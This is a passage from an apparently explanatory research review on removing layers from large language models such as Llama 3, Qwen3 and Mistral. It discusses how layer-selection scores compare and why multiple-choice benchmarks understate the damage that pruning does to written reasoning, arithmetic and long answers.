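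That inference depends on having deleted the right layers. If using the score means removing a layer that reasoning needs and keeping one that it doesn't, reasoning will appear to need every layer. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B. They saw similar trends with the original method. When they instead chose layers by how much removing them reduced accuracy on each task's training questions, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after they removed seven of the 32 layers (22%), compared with about 79% for the full model.

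This weakens the claim that reasoning needs nearly every layer, at least for HellaSwag. But it doesn't follow that the better result came from the better score, because the new method differed from the old one in several ways:

- It measured accuracy, where the original measured the angle between vectors.
- It could delete layers from anywhere in the stack, where the original had to delete one consecutive block.
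- It ranked the layers again after each deletion.
- It used questions with known answers from the task itself.

To separate some of these effects, the researchers also ran the cosine score iteratively, recomputing the scores after deleting each layer. HellaSwag accuracy then fell less abruptly than with the original method, so part of the improvement came from the iterative procedure.

Their later pruning experiments allow a closer comparison. When they ranked the layers once and removed eight, HellaSwag accuracy was 71.1% if they chose layers by cosine score and 74.5% if they chose by accuracy. When they re-ranked after each deletion, the figures were 69.5% and 71.5%. Choosing by accuracy therefore gave results two or three points higher on this task. Re-ranking made both methods slightly worse, so it probably wasn't what helped in the iterative run. More likely, it helped that the iterative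 run could remove layers that aren't next to each other.

The model kept most of its HellaSwag accuracy with a quarter of its layers removed, whichever score they used. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they removed layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B. Removing an early layer lowered HellaSwag accuracy by up to 30 points, but removing a middle or late one barely changed it and occasionally raised it.

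HellaSwag may be a poor test of reasoning, because the model only has to judge which of four endings is most plausible, without working anything out in writing. GSM8K requires written working, and changing the score helped much less on it. Hinostroza and colleagues report little damage on GSM8K after deleting two layers, compared with seven on HellaSwag. The evidence therefore supports the original claim better for mathematics than for common sense.

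### Multiple choice can hide the damage

None of the ten datasets in the correlation study requires a model to write a full answer. The model either predicts one token or assigns probabilities to answers that the test supplies, so a pruned model could do well on all ten and still be unable to answer a user's question.

Two measures can disagree about the same pruned model even when neither requires written answers. As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, their healed models became steadily but only slightly worse at predicting web text, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy fell sharply to the level of random guessing.

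To compare ways of testing, Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU in three formats. Two formats compared the probabilities of given answers, and the third let the model write until it reached an answer. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter in the first two formats, but removing middle or deep layers also did substantial damage when the models had to write.

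The questions were the same, so harder material can't explain the extra damage. The researchers attribute it to the need for multi-step reasoning and coherence over a long answer. It could also come from a more mundane failure, such as not putting the answer in the format the grading program expects.

This matters for the cosine score because late layers usually have low scores. If written answers depend more on those layers, the correlations in Pythia, Mistral and OLMo would probably have been even weaker with written answers as the outcome. That isn't certain, because the last layer tends to have a high score and can also be vital. For example, Qwen3-8B lost more than half of its accuracy on GSM8K without certain layers, including its last.

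In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then tested the models' written answers on GSM8K (maths), HumanEval+ (programming) and XSum (news summaries). Removing particular layers, which differed from model to model, sharply reduced accuracy in maths and programming. Summaries stayed largely stable unless the removal made the model's writing break down generally.

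The length of the answer therefore doesn't explain the damage by itself. Men and colleagues had seen summaries collapse in two 7B models, but only after deleting about a quarter of each model. Removing one layer evidently harms summaries much less than calculations.

The pruned models' mistakes were often elementary. In a problem about chickens and eggs, one pruned model correctly worked out that there were 32 chickens, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192. In a program, a pruned model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one. Errors like this became much more common when Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 from Qwen.

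The next experiment tested arithmetic without requiring the model to generate text. The model received questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and only had to give the right digit the highest probability. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama still reduced accuracy substantially across 200 of these problems. This is good evidence that the layer supports the calculation itself, because the model didn't have to write out its reasoning or follow an answer format.

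The gap remains after heavier pruning and repair. Shrestha and colleagues used the cosine score to remove a quarter of Llama's layers, then fine-tuned the model on answers that the original had written. It recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests that required written answers. Fine-tuning all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems didn't close the gap either:

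| Model | GSM8K accuracy before pruning | Best accuracy after pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the pruned Qwen and Llama scored only 2.1% and 0.9%. Fine-tuning therefore improved the scores a lot, and more data might improve them further. But the results show that a good multiple-choice score after fine-tuning doesn't guarantee good performance in mathematics.

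Longer reasoning seems to be even more sensitive to layer removal. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) deleted layers from Qwen3-8B by cosine score and tested it on MMLU and on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve. MMLU accuracy declined gradually, but AIME24 accuracy collapsed after one deletion and was close to zero once 10% of the layers were removed.

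The results for deleting a single layer aren't entirely consistent. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models between 512 and 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Qwen3-8B still did better with more tokens after losing one layer, and stopped improving only after losing two or three. A second model, s1.1-7B, was already badly impaired after losing one. AIME24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so it's hard to tell exactly how many deletions make performance collapse. But the difference from MMLU is too large to be explained by the small number of problems.

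Small errors could accumulate over a long answer. If a pruned model had a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each token, it would finish a 200-token answer without a fatal mistake about 82% of the time, but a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. This is only a rough picture, because models can correct some of their mistakes. Some of the pruned models seemed to lose that ability. One found the right prime number for a problem, then repeated the same statement about it until the answer ended.

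Gromov and colleagues considered this explanation and found evidence against it. They asked pruned versions of Llama 2 70B to reason in writing before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy held up well as they deleted layers. But this was a poor test. The intact model scored about 43% with written reasoning and 69% without it, so the reasoning seems to have hurt more than it helped. MMLU also relies heavily on recalled facts, and a model can sometimes pick the right option even when its reasoning is faulty. The arithmetic test shows that length can't be the whole explanation, but the AIME24 results suggest that it increases the loss of accuracy.

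Wang and colleagues also damaged long reasoning when they deleted layers from the end of the stack or merged neighbouring layers, so the problem is not specific to the cosine score. Some of the loss may be unavoidable in a shallower model, however well an engineer chooses the layers.

A study of another kind of pruning suggests why multiple-choice accuracy falls so little. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept all of Qwen3-8B's layers but set half of its weights to zero. They tested the same factual questions in nine languages with no options, with four options shown in the prompt, and by comparing the probabilities of the four options. To make the formats comparable, they divided each fall in accuracy by the amount the model could have lost. The result was 0.21 with no options, 0.10 with options shown and 0.05 with probabilities.

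Pruning usually moved the right answer down only a few places in the model's ranking. Among questions that the pruned model could answer only when given options, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of about 152,000. A model that always writes its most probable token would miss it, but in a multiple-choice test the tokens ranked above it usually aren't among the options, so the model still chooses correctly. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one right answer barely changed, from 57.0% before pruning to 56.3% after. The share the model got right with its single most probable answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8%.

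Removing whole layers may work differently, because the arithmetic test already limits the model to ten digits and still shows a large loss. Without those layers, the model may still come close to recalling a fact but not to getting a calculation right.

Written answers are also harder to grade fairly. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which was marked wrong although 1427 is in the 15th century. Some of the apparent damage in written answers may therefore be a loss of precision or a change of wording. Arithmetic and program tests are less prone to this problem, because a wrong digit or an unclosed bracket is an error however the rest is phrased.
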